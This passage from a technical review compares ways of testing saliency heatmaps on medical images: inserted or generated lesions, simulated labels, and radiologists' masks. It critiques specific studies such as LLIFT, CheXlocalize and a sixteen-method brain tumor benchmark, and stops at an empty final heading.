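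A network trained on real patients could use brain shrinkage as evidence of hyperintensities, and an accurate heatmap would then mark regions far from any lesion. Adding shrinkage to the scans would make them more realistic, but the lesion mask would no longer cover everything the heatmap should mark. Adding the displacement of tissue around a large tumor would have the same effect. One reason to leave out these changes is to keep the correct answer known.

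The task is the least realistic part, since no doctor has to sort brains by whether their lesions are round or elongated. Estimating the total volume of the hyperintensities would be closer to clinical practice. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to do this with real lesions, and its estimates explained 93% of the variation in volume between people. Volume estimation would also suit inserted lesions, because every lesion adds to the total and the network would have to use all of them, whereas it can identify their shape from just one.

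### Traces of the edit

Inserting a lesion can leave traces that no scanner produces, such as a seam at the border, a patch with too little noise, or a slight blur from software that compresses the image and rebuilds it. If the experimenter edits only the images in one class, a classifier can learn the traces instead of the lesion. That classifier will be just as accurate on new test images, because the traces and the lesion always occur together.

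If a model relies on traces left by the insertion, the effect on a heatmap's score depends on where those traces are. If they lie inside the lesion, an accurate heatmap still marks the right place, but the explanation method had an easier target than a real lesion. If they are spread over the whole image, an accurate heatmap marks pixels far from the lesion, and the scoring counts them as errors.

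Such traces can be far too weak for a person to see. Suppose the editing software lowers the noise in every pixel of a 270 by 270 slice by 1%. From $N$ pixels with independent noise, a program can estimate the noise level with a relative standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2N}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times 72{,}900}} \approx 0.26\%$$

The reduction is almost four times this error, so a classifier could detect it in most slices if the original scans all had the same noise level. Noise levels vary between real scans, which makes the reduction harder to detect, but a network can also combine several kinds of trace.

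Budding and colleagues (2021) edited only the images in the lesion class, so a model could in principle have learned to detect the edit instead of the lesion. Oliveira and colleagues edited both classes in the same way, which removes most of this risk because the presence of an edit no longer predicts the label. Sham edits serve the same purpose when the task is to tell scans with lesions from scans without them.

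### LLIFT

*Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, published in July 2026, describes an attempt to replace hand-drawn lesions with learned ones. The framework, LLIFT, has two versions. The first is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones:

1. The generator receives a healthy slice, a square box at a random place, and random numbers that make each result different.
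2. It draws new content inside the box. All pixels outside the box keep their values.
3. The discriminator compares the results with training images that contain lesions. It looks at each image twice, once whole and once with the box blanked out, and combines what it finds.
4. The two networks train in turn, so the generator has to draw increasingly convincing lesions.

The discriminator needs the whole image because a patch alone doesn't show whether a lesion fits its surroundings. But when it was given only the whole image, it largely failed to detect changes as small as a lesion.

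The researchers also had to keep the discriminator from learning an editing shortcut. If they had blanked out the box only in generated images, the discriminator would have learned to recognize the blanking, so they blanked out a random box in the training images too, although this sometimes erased part of a lesion.

The precaution of blanking out the box gives the discriminator another clue. Blanking removes every lesion from a generated image, but a training image usually still has lesions elsewhere. Nothing the generator draws inside the box can remove this difference. The researchers consider this useful pressure on the generator, but it may also have contributed to the unstable training they report.

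The second version adapts Stable Diffusion, an image generator already trained on a huge collection of pictures:

1. For each training image with lesions, the program takes the lesion mask of a different image and draws a slightly enlarged rectangle around it.
2. It blanks out this rectangle in a copy of the training image.
3. It adds noise to a compressed form of the training image, and the network learns to predict the noise with the blanked copy as a guide.
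4. To make a new image, the program blanks out one to four boxes in a healthy slice and generates a complete picture.
5. It keeps the generated pixels inside the boxes and restores the original ones everywhere else.

The last step is the blending formula

$$\hat{x}_{\text{blended}} = (1 - m)\odot x + m \odot \hat{x}$$

where $x$ is the healthy slice, $\hat{x}$ is the generated picture, $m$ is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Without this step, compressing and rebuilding the slice would slightly change pixels throughout the brain, and a classifier could use those changes. A seam at the edge of the box is still possible.

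Taking the rectangle from a different image stops the network from learning where lesions usually lie. But in the training image, that rectangle mostly covers healthy tissue, so training largely rewards the network for filling it with healthy tissue. This may be why some generated boxes contained gaps or brain structures that did not look like lesions.

Both versions also have a disadvantage for scoring, because the known region is the box and not the outline of the lesion. Suppose a box of 40 by 40 pixels contains a lesion of 300 pixels. A heatmap that ranks the lesion first and everything else at random would have a top-n precision of only about 0.2, because the score uses the 1,600 highest-ranked pixels.

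### A distance that healthy scans would match

The researchers measured their results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network trained on photographs converts each image into a list of features, and the FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these features in two sets of images:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

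A lower value means that the sets are more alike. The paper gives these distances:

| Sets compared | GAN version | Diffusion version |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and healthy | 27.87 | not given |
| Healthy and with lesions | 41.75 | 5.84 |
| Generated and with lesions | 41.69 | 7.61 |
| Generated and healthy | not given | 4.78 |

A generator that returned the healthy slices unchanged would exactly match the paper's reference, which is the distance between healthy images and images with lesions. Distances comparable to that reference therefore don't show that the inserted lesions are realistic, though the paper's summary presents them as a success. The GAN's images were only 0.06 closer to the images with lesions than the healthy slices were, and the diffusion model's images were further away than the healthy slices. A better reference would be the distance between two sets of images with lesions,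 which the paper does not give.

The researchers acknowledge that the GAN's FID could be read as showing no improvement, but point out that the generators change only a small part of each slice, so the unchanged background dominates the score. This is a fair defense, and the lesions may look better than the FID indicates, but it also means the FID can't be used to show that they are realistic. The researchers suggest computing the FID only for the edited region, or running a separately trained lesion classifier on the results.

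Even a perfect score would not have shown whether the inserted lesions are realistic enough, because the "pathological" training images contained Oliveira and colleagues' artificial lesions. The researchers say that "realistic" refers to the real anatomy and the type of task, not to clinical disease.

MSRepaint, a generator that Zhang and colleagues presented in September 2026, was trained on scans of patients with multiple sclerosis. It draws lesions that match across T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR images, which avoids the contrast error in the brain slices. It also follows a lesion mask voxel by voxel instead of filling a box. Software trained on its images outlined lesions better in several sets of real scans than software trained on a small standard set of real scans. Zhang and colleagues did not test heatmaps with these lesions, but the lesions look better suited to that purpose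 than LLIFT's.

### A radiologist and 100 nodules

Reader tests, in which radiologists try to tell artificial lesions from real ones, are the most common check of appearance. Kannan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* for a generator trained on 2,950 real lung nodules. The user chooses the nodule type, a mask from a library of real shapes, and a histogram of densities. The histogram is meant to preserve the texture that distinguishes hazy nodules from solid ones, which similar generators tend to smooth out. The program places nodules only inside the lung and handles those near its surface separately.

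One radiologist judged 50 real and 50 generated nodules, first in tightly cropped images and then in the full lung:

| | Real nodules judged real | Generated nodules judged generated | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped | 36 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 66% |
| Full lung | 28 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 56% |

The radiologist noticed some difference between real and inserted nodules in the cropped images, since guessing would produce 66 or more correct answers out of 100 only about once in 1,000 attempts. The 56% accuracy on the full lung is compatible with guessing, but also with a true accuracy of up to about 66%. Kannan and colleagues take the drop from 66% to 56% as a sign that the generator places nodules plausibly. If the two rounds are treated as independent samples, however, a drop of this size could easily be due to chance. The radiologist may also have looked less closely at each nodule's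 texture when the whole lung was visible. Kannan and colleagues call for larger studies with several readers.

Even a clear pass would show only that people can't see the difference; a network may still detect it. This generator rebuilds the entire CT from a compressed form. LLIFT's blending restores the original voxels around the nodule, but the published procedure for this generator has no such step. In a heatmap test, a classifier might therefore recognize the edited scans from traces anywhere in the lung. Restoring the voxels would prevent this, as would running the healthy scans through the same compression. The reader test in the Sybil audit also doesn't show whether a network could detect the edits.

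Kannan and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a different experiment, in which they trained a network to recognize nodule types and tested it on real nodules. For part-solid nodules, the rarest type, the ROC-AUC was about 0.80 when they trained the network on real scans and stayed near 0.80 when they replaced all the real scans with generated nodules. The generated nodules must therefore contain much of what a network needs to recognize the real type. The generator itself learned from real nodules, so this doesn't show that artificial data can replace data from patients. For a heatmap test, though, it matters more whether a network treats real and generated nodules alike than whether a radiologist does.

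### Using heatmaps to show that a lesion is realistic

*MAM-E* judged an inserted lesion by whether heatmaps from Grad-CAM, plain gradients and occlusion marked it. This works only if the heatmaps are reliable, so it would be circular to then use the same lesions to show that heatmaps are reliable. Both conclusions could be wrong. For example, an explanation method that simply responds to edges might mark an unrealistic lesion because it has a sharp border, which would make the lesion look realistic and the method look reliable.

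Occlusion is a partial exception, because it directly measures changes in the classifier's output. A large change when the gray square covers the lesion is evidence that the classifier uses something there, although the square is also an unnatural edit. The classifier might still be responding to traces of the insertion.

Checking the lesion without heatmaps avoids this circularity. The experimenter can record the classifier's output before and after the insertion, compare the change with the effect of a sham edit, and see whether real lesions of similar size have a similar effect. Only lesions that pass these checks should be used to test heatmaps. *MAM-E* reports no such comparison, shows heatmaps for only one image, and describes its work on inserted lesions as preliminary.

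The paper also includes a reader test, in which a radiologist with 30 years of experience rated 53 mammograms, about half of them synthetic, on a scale from definitely synthetic to definitely real. The ROC-AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing. This result isn't evidence about inserted lesions, because the radiologist judged whole synthetic mammograms, not lesions inserted into real ones. The images were also too coarse to show microcalcifications properly.

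### Real scans with simulated labels

An experimenter can avoid editing traces by leaving the scans unchanged and inventing the label. Siegel and colleagues did this because they think inserted lesions turn the task into detecting artificial patterns, so the results may not hold for real anatomy.

Their labels come from measurements of brain structures. A raw measurement won't do, because the sizes of different structures are correlated and a network could estimate the hippocampus from the ventricles. The researchers therefore took up to several hundred measurements of other structures and summarized them in components $p_1, \dots, p_K$, which capture what the structures have in common. They subtracted the part of the target measurement $y$ that these components predict:

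$$y_{\text{corrected}} = y - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\, p_k$$

They then built two artificial diseases from the corrected measurements. People have the first if the gyrus rectus, a fold at the base of the frontal lobe, has a large area and the caudate, a structure deep in the brain, has a small volume. People have the second if the postcentral gyrus is thick and the hippocampus is small. "Large" means above the 60th percentile and "small" means at or below the 40th, and they left out people in between on either measurement. About 29,000 people remained for each disease, a quarter of whom had it. The correct heatmap for each disease marks both of the structures that define it.

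The networks reached accuracies of 83% and 80%. Always answering "healthy" would have been right about 75% of the time, so the networks had learned the diseases only partly. The rule also makes it less certain what a heatmap should mark in healthy people. Someone with a small gyrus rectus can't have the first disease whatever the size of the caudate, so an accurate heatmap might mark only one of the two structures.

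The comparison with photographs showed that SmoothGrad did best on the brain scans. Grad-CAM's heatmaps were often diffuse and missed the target, and layer-wise relevance propagation marked large areas outside it.

When the researchers removed the target structure and trained new networks, predictions worsened less for some structures than for others. The share of variation explained fell from 74% to 0% for the intensity of the pallidum, a deep brain structure, and from 72% to 4% for the hippocampus, but only from 77% to 31% for the brain stem. The manuscript gives the margin removed around each structure as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. The discrepancy matters because a 20 mm margin around a small structure would also remove much of the surrounding brain.

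The paper's discussion goes too far in treating all importance outside the target structure as an error of the explanation method. To predict the corrected measurement, a network must estimate both the structure and the components the researchers subtracted, which depend on the rest of the brain. The rest of the brain is then a suppressor, and removing the target can't reveal this. The paper's supplement concedes the point but argues that medical heatmaps should leave suppressors out anyway. Suppressors could explain some of the marks that layer-wise relevance propagation made outside the target, but not why Grad-CAM missed the target.

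Offenberg, De Luca and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized lesion-symptom mapping using explainable artificial intelligence*, used real lesions but simulated the label, a cognitive score. Lesion-symptom mapping aims to identify the brain regions where damage affects thinking. The lesions were white matter hyperintensities, mapped in 821 memory clinic patients. The researchers chose three cubes, each 10 mm wide, in places where at least ten patients had lesions. To calculate a patient's score, they added up the fraction of each cube that lesions filled and rescaled the sum to between 0 and 1.

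They trained a convolutional network to predict the score from the lesion map and applied occlusion. They compared the results with the weights of two simpler models, support vector regression and a small fully connected network. The last column of the table is calculated from the published factors.

| Model | Variation explained | Area under the precision-recall curve | Importance inside cubes ÷ outside | Same, with a 5 mm margin |
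|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector regression | 88% | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.4 |
| Fully connected network | 86% | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| Convolutional network with occlusion | 96% | 0.63 | 1.02 | 17 |

Occlusion scored worst on the precision-recall curve but by far the best on the ratio, because its errors were mostly just outside the cubes, while the other two maps had weak marks all over the brain. Occlusion moves a block of 5 by 5 by 5 voxels through the map, so some spillover is unavoidable.

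The lesions in this study have real shapes and locations, and they occur together as they do in patients. This brings back the problem of proxies, because a patient with many lesions in the cubes usually has many elsewhere. Total lesion volume alone explained 73% of the variation in the simulated scores. A model could therefore rely partly on lesions outside the cubes, and an accurate map would mark them.

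The label is also much easier to predict than a real one. Total lesion volume explained only 1% of the variation in the patients' actual scores for attention and executive function, and the best model explained 29%. Offenberg and colleagues deliberately kept the simulation simple to show that the method worked at all, then added random noise to the simulated scores. When half of the mixture was noise, a perfect model could have explained 50% of the variation, and the ratio for occlusion fell from 1.02 to 0.17. When three-quarters was noise, the limit was 10% and the ratio fell below 0.01. Real scores probably fall between these two noise levels, so the good result for the clean scores is weak evidence about maps for actual patients.

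Inserting lesions makes the images less natural than those used with simulated labels, but it leaves the experimenter more certain about what the model uses. A method that does well in both kinds of test therefore has much better support than one that does well in only one.

### What failing a simple test shows

Tests with unrealistic lesions can still rule out explanation methods. A method that can't find a distinct spot when only the spot predicts the label is unlikely to find a faint one among scars and blood vessels. But these tests can't show that the remaining methods are safe to use.

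A hypothetical example shows why failing the simple test is stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose 90% of the methods that work on real disease pass, and so do 60% of the methods that don't. If a method had a 50% chance of working before the test, a pass raises that probability to 60%, and a fail lowers it to 20%. A pass would be even weaker evidence if more of the methods that don't work also passed.

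The reply holds only if real disease is harder in the same way as the test, which isn't always true. Integrated gradients with a black baseline may miss a dark inserted lesion but work well on FLAIR hyperintensities, which are bright. Grad-CAM may be too coarse for a spot 10 pixels wide and still locate a large tumor. Such failures show only that a method is unsuitable for certain lesions.

An explanation method's failure on artificial lesions counts more against it if the cause would also be present in a real scan. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution mostly reproduced the background in the brain slices used by Budding and colleagues, although the network had learned to detect the lesions. Real scans have the same background anatomy, and more realistic lesions would not remove it.

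## How the results compare with expert annotation

An explanation method that marks inserted lesions may still miss real disease. Researchers usually check this by comparing its heatmaps with expert masks, and they have done so for many of the same methods, mostly on chest X-rays. Three studies used both an artificial and a real reference, and each found that the two ranked its methods in a broadly similar order. Results from different studies agree much less. For example, Grad-CAM ranked first of seven methods on chest X-rays but last of sixteen on brain tumors.

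### Chest X-rays outlined by two groups of radiologists

CheXlocalize is a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital on which radiologists outlined ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a lung lesion. Its creators used it in a 2022 study to test Grad-CAM, two related methods (Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM), integrated gradients, DeepLift, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. Two radiologists drew the masks that counted as correct. Three others outlined the same findings so that the researchers could compare the heatmaps with a human score.

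The researchers measured intersection over union and the hit rate, which is the share of findings for which the heatmap's highest pixel lies inside the mask. To measure the human hit rate, the second group of radiologists picked the most representative point of each finding.

Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, did best overall. On average, its overlap with the masks was 24% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76% lower. Small and irregular findings were the hardest to localize, which is consistent with the coarse grid Grad-CAM uses for its heatmaps. The network recognized tubes, pacemakers and other devices almost perfectly (ROC-AUC 0.97), but the heatmap's highest-valued pixel lay on the device in only 36% of cases.

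For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), Grad-CAM's overlap was more than twice the radiologists'. A coarse heatmap is unlikely to outline a disease better than three specialists, and Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher for any finding. So the two groups of radiologists probably agreed on where the consolidation was but drew its border differently.

### Pneumothorax, pneumonia and the average mask

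The 2020 study *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* compared eight methods on X-rays of pneumothorax and pneumonia. The researchers used the average of all expert masks in the training and validation images as a null baseline, which is the same for every patient. They also trained networks directly on expert masks to show what a purpose-built tool could achieve.

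The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on expert masks | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best explanation method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions of the image, was the only method that beat the average mask on both diseases. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad did significantly worse than the average mask on pneumothorax.

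XRAI then failed the randomization test on both diseases. In this version of the test, a method passed if its heatmaps from before and after randomizing the network were less alike than the heatmaps of two different patients. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Because XRAI failed on both, its good scores may come largely from how it divides the image into regions. XRAI also gave the most similar heatmaps for two separately trained networks, but this is probably not a strength, since the method responds so little to training.

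Guided backpropagation passed on both diseases, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that its output barely changed when they randomized a network's weights. The two studies used different criteria, so passing this test is weak evidence that the method reflects what the network learned.

### Breast cancer on mammograms

In *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods* (2024), Cerekci, Alis and colleagues collected mammograms from three hospitals, 1,496 from women with cancer and 1,496 from women without it. Three radiologists worked together to draw boxes around the cancers, using the pathology reports. The researchers trained a convolutional network on three-quarters of the women and tested its heatmaps on the rest.

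A heatmap counted as a hit if its highest-valued pixel lay inside the annotated box or within 15 pixels of it, in an image 512 pixels wide. Grad-CAM hit the cancer in 41% of cases, Eigen-CAM in 35% and Grad-CAM++ in 30%. The network missed 31% of the cancers, but excluding those raised the hit rates by at most one percentage point, so the misses don't explain why the rates are low. The study has no null baseline, so it is hard to tell how much better 41% is than the hit rate from picking a random spot in the breast.

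Researchers in Finland compared Grad-CAM heatmaps from four published cancer detectors with expert outlines of the cancers of 191 women. They used the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The detectors' median scores ranged from 4% to 38%, even though the researchers chose the cutoff for each heatmap that gave the greatest overlap. The most accurate detector had the lowest score. The researchers concluded that good detectors use large parts of the breast, not just the lesion. That may be right, but Grad-CAM may instead have misrepresented this detector, and the expert outlines can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

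### Results from 2025 and 2026

Heatmaps in newer tests still fall well short of radiologists. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital. On 520 CheXlocalize findings, Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 58% with the DenseNet and 38% with the transformer, compared with 89% for radiologists. The relative gap is no smaller than in the 2022 work, although the networks and the set of findings differ.

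The average combines very different results for different findings. With the convolutional network, Grad-CAM's highest-valued pixel was in the right place for 96% of enlarged hearts at the training hospital, but for only 5% of cases of thickened pleura in a Vietnamese dataset.

The high figure for hearts is less impressive than it looks, because the heart is always in about the same place. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much predictable positions help by comparing a box around the marked part of each heatmap with boxes of the same size that were shifted, placed at random or centered in the image. For enlarged hearts, one of these control boxes was right every time by a lenient standard. Of seven other findings, Grad-CAM and the older class activation maps beat the best control on only two to four. On CheXlocalize they did so on two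 or three findings, while the radiologists' outlines beat shifted copies of themselves on four to seven of the seven or eight testable findings.

Very small lesions remain a problem too. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) scored heatmaps for 49 correctly classified photographs of diseased retinas. The highest-valued pixel lay on a lesion in 12% of the images for Grad-CAM and 16% for HiResCAM, a related method. Both had an average Dice score of about 0.13.

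A finer grid does not always improve overlap with expert masks. *AtomEx* (2026) presents an explanation method for vision transformers. Its overlap with CheXlocalize masks was between 0.23 and 0.30 for edema and for fluid around the lungs, and doubling the grid from 28 to 56 cells per side left it almost unchanged. *XBench* (2025) and *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) extend tests against expert masks to models that process both images and text.

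Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether doctors could use a heatmap to recognize when the model is wrong. They divided the share of a heatmap's importance inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers, so an even heatmap gets a value of 1. With the convolutional network, the typical value was about 1.6 for both correct and incorrect positive answers. When the researchers calibrated an error detector at the training hospital, adding this measure to the model's own confidence raised the detector's ROC-AUC by at most 0.011. When they refitted the detector at each new hospital, the measure improved the detection of missed findings by up to 0.05 but still did not help identify false alarms. Because the chest is a large target, the measure doesn't distinguish a heatmap on the right lesion from one on healthy lung. The results are therefore good evidence only against assuming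 that an answer is correct because its heatmap highlights a sensible area.

### Sixteen methods on real and synthetic brain tumors

In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) provide the most useful comparison of the two references. They scored sixteen explanation methods on real brain tumors with masks and on synthetic tumors. Both tasks were to tell low-grade from high-grade tumors using four types of MRI image: T1, T1 with a contrast agent, T2 and FLAIR.

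A tumor can be informative on one type of image and useless on another, so Jin and colleagues designed a score called modality-specific feature importance (MSFI). It weights each image type $m$ by its importance to the model, $\varphi_m$:

$$\text{MSFI} = \frac{1}{\sum_m \varphi_m}\sum_m \varphi_m\,\frac{\sum_{i\in L_m} S_m^i}{\sum_i S_m^i}$$

Here $S_m^i$ is the heatmap's positive score for pixel $i$ in image type $m$, and $L_m$ is the tumor mask. For example, suppose the contrast image has weight 0.6 and FLAIR has weight 0.4. If half of the positive score in the contrast image and a quarter of that in FLAIR lies in the tumor, the MSFI is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

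For the real tumors, the weights are Shapley values. The researchers blanked out the tumor in every combination of image types and recorded how the network's accuracy changed.

An image generator drew the synthetic tumors, using round shapes for low-grade and irregular shapes for high-grade. The shape in the contrast image always matched the label, the shape in the FLAIR image matched it 70% of the time, and the other two image types carried no information about it. The researchers then tested the network on cases where the contrast and FLAIR shapes contradicted each other, which gave unusually direct evidence of which image it used. Its prediction matched the shape in the contrast image in 99% of cases, so they gave that image type a weight of 1 and the other three a weight of 0.

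However, the MSFI does not measure how a heatmap divides importance between image types, because it calculates the share of importance inside the tumor separately for each type. In the synthetic test, a heatmap could put 99% of its importance on FLAIR and still get a perfect score if the remaining 1% lay on the tumor in the contrast image. The researchers measured agreement on image types with a separate score.

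The table gives the average MSFI for eleven of the methods. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a guided backpropagation heatmap.

| Method | Real tumors | Synthetic tumors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Input times gradient | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Plain gradients | 0.34 | 0.19 |
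| Occlusion | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Deconvolution | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The rankings of all sixteen methods on real and synthetic tumors have a rank correlation of 0.84 (calculated here from the published averages). This is high, especially since the network was a small three-dimensional one for the real tumors and a two-dimensional DenseNet-121 for the synthetic ones. But DeepLift, which ranked first on real tumors, scored less than half as much as guided backpropagation on synthetic ones.

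A shared bias could also produce this agreement. Tumors often stand out on contrast and FLAIR images, and several of the better methods multiply by pixel values, which gives the black area around the brain no importance. Jin and colleagues didn't score an edge filter or the unprocessed scan. Doing so would have shown how much of the ranking comes from the images alone.

The absolute scores, averaged over the sixteen methods, were about half as high on the synthetic tumors as in the test against expert annotations. Scores varied a lot between patients in both tests.

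### A brighter hippocampus and Alzheimer's disease

*Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* tested its methods on simulated scans before applying them to patients. In half of the simulated scans, the researchers brightened the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, by a random amount. They added noise to all the scans and trained networks to identify the altered ones, which the networks did with about 90% accuracy.

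To test the methods on real disease, the researchers trained other networks to distinguish 250 people with Alzheimer's disease from 252 without it, then averaged each method's heatmaps into one map. They compared these maps with a summary of 77 earlier studies of where the disease shrinks the brain. The summary doesn't depend on one radiologist's judgment, but it describes groups, so it can't show whether a heatmap is right for an individual patient.

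The table gives the best Dice score for each method. The last row is for the weights of a support vector machine, a simpler linear model.

| Method | Simulated, one person's scan | Simulated, 250 people's scans | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.703 | 0.804 | 0.550 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.540 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.581 | 0.766 | 0.502 |
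| Support vector machine | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.479 |

Integrated gradients ranked first in all three tests, but on the real disease it led guided Grad-CAM by only 0.01. The lower ranks varied, with the linear model second on one person's scan and last in the other two tests.

All these scores are optimistic because the researchers tried 17 levels of smoothing and 50 cutoffs for each map and reported the combination that best matched the reference. The simulation may also have favored integrated gradients, which tends to mark bright pixels when the baseline is black. Real Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus instead of brightening it, so the result on patients is better evidence for integrated gradients, even though its lead there is smaller.

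### Circles, tumors and tuberculosis

*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) compares four methods on noise images with circles, brain tumor scans and chest X-rays of tuberculosis. Class activation maps and Grad-CAM explain a classifier. VA-GAN and Murtaza's own CX-GAN instead use image generators that learn to make a diseased image look healthy, and the changes they make serve as the heatmap.

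| Method | Circles | Brain tumors | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| VA-GAN | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| CX-GAN | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The numbers are intersection over union. The methods rank in the same order for circles and brain tumors, but VA-GAN falls behind Grad-CAM on tuberculosis. That reversal is unreliable because VA-GAN is ahead by Dice score, and at least one of its two scores must be wrong. An image with an intersection over union of $J$ has a Dice score of $2J/(1+J)$. This function is concave, so VA-GAN's average $J$ of 0.29 allows an average Dice score of at most 0.45, but the paper reports 0.54.

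The large difference between the two classifier-based rows is also puzzling. Chapagai and colleagues point out that, on the kind of network class activation maps require, Grad-CAM on the last layer gives the same map as class activation mapping, with the negative values removed. The difference therefore probably comes from the choice of network, layer or cutoff.

A more basic problem is that the generators do not explain a classifier. They learn how diseased and healthy images differ, which suits a test against disease masks. Their high scores show that they can find the disease, but the generators do not show a hospital why its classifier gave an answer.

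### Where the two kinds of test disagree

The table sets the results for the main methods side by side, including the earlier tests on brain slices.

| Method | Artificial or simulated lesions | Real disease |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Among the best on brain slices and best on the brightened hippocampus | Best on Alzheimer's disease, worse than the average mask on pneumothorax |
| Grad-CAM | Last of 16 on synthetic tumors | First of 7 on CheXlocalize, last of 16 on real tumors |
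| Guided backpropagation | First of 16 on synthetic tumors, mostly copied the background in one brain test | Near the top on real tumors, no better than the average mask on pneumothorax |
| SmoothGrad | 15th of 16 on synthetic tumors | 12th of 16 on real tumors, best on white matter lesions |
| LIME | Near the bottom on brain slices and synthetic tumors | 14th of 16 on real tumors |

LIME's results are poor, and they are the most consistent across studies. The worst conflicts in the results for Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad are between studies of real disease, so artificial lesions can't have caused them.

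Lesion size probably explains much of Grad-CAM's performance. The first group's masks in CheXlocalize cover a median of 19% of the X-ray, while the two spots Budding and colleagues inserted cover about 0.6% of a brain slice. Each cell of a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM grid covers 0.5% of the image, so a highlighted area of several cells fits inside a typical chest finding but extends far beyond the border of a small lesion.

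The network and the task also affect the score. Two studies tested Grad-CAM on brain tumors from versions of the same public collection. Jin and colleagues used a network that graded tumors from whole three-dimensional scans, and Grad-CAM's intersection over union was 0.02. Murtaza used one that detected whether a flat slice showed a tumor, and the figure was 0.55. The scores differ so much between these two tests on real tumors that one Grad-CAM score is little help in predicting how the method will do on another model.

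The choice of score also favors some methods. Integrated gradients produces grainy heatmaps, which overlap poorly with a solid mask unless smoothed. In the Alzheimer's study, smoothing raised the method's Dice score by up to 0.19, far more than its lead over the other methods. The hit rate needs no smoothing, but *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) warns that when the annotations are boxes, it doesn't distinguish between methods whose heatmaps are compact and centered.

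None of these studies tested the same methods on the same trained network against both inserted lesions and expert masks of the same disease. Lung nodules would be a good starting point because radiologists have already outlined the real nodules in LIDC-IDRI, and Koser and colleagues have transplanted some of them into healthy scans. Each method could produce heatmaps for the original nodules and the transplanted copies, using one model that responds to both. If a method did well on the copies but badly on the originals, the possible explanations would be the surrounding tissue, traces of the edit and the model's use of other signs of disease, since the network and the lesion's shape would be the same in both cases.

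### Errors in expert masks

Radiologists disagree most about borders. Qiu compared 1,294 findings that both CheXlocalize groups had outlined. In the median case, the second group's mask covered only 68% of the area of the first group's, although both groups had the same instructions. A heatmap that matched the smaller mask perfectly would then have an intersection over union of at most 0.68 with the larger one. Such differences can also change how explanation methods rank, because larger outlines favor methods with coarse heatmaps.

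Experts also leave findings out. The second group did not mark 37 findings that the first group had outlined, even though the researchers had told them which findings were present. In ChestX-ray14, another large collection, a single radiologist drew each box after seeing a label that software had extracted from the written report. If a heatmap marks a lesion that the radiologist missed, the scoring counts that mark as an error.

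Asking doctors to rate heatmaps directly doesn't solve the problem, because doctors may not agree with each other. The six neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

Imprecise borders in expert masks matter less when methods are scored by hit rate, which ignores most of the border. On that measure, the CheXlocalize radiologists agreed 89% of the time. Using several experts and a pathology report can reduce the number of missed lesions. When researchers also publish a human score, readers can see how much of the gap between an explanation method and the expert masks comes from disagreement among experts.

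Drawing a mask more carefully doesn't help if the model didn't use what the mask shows. Chest tubes treat pneumothorax, so a network may recognize treated patients by the tube, most of which can lie outside the mask. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* gives this example and adds that small lungs or a portable scanner can suggest a patient is in the hospital.

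### Which reference to use

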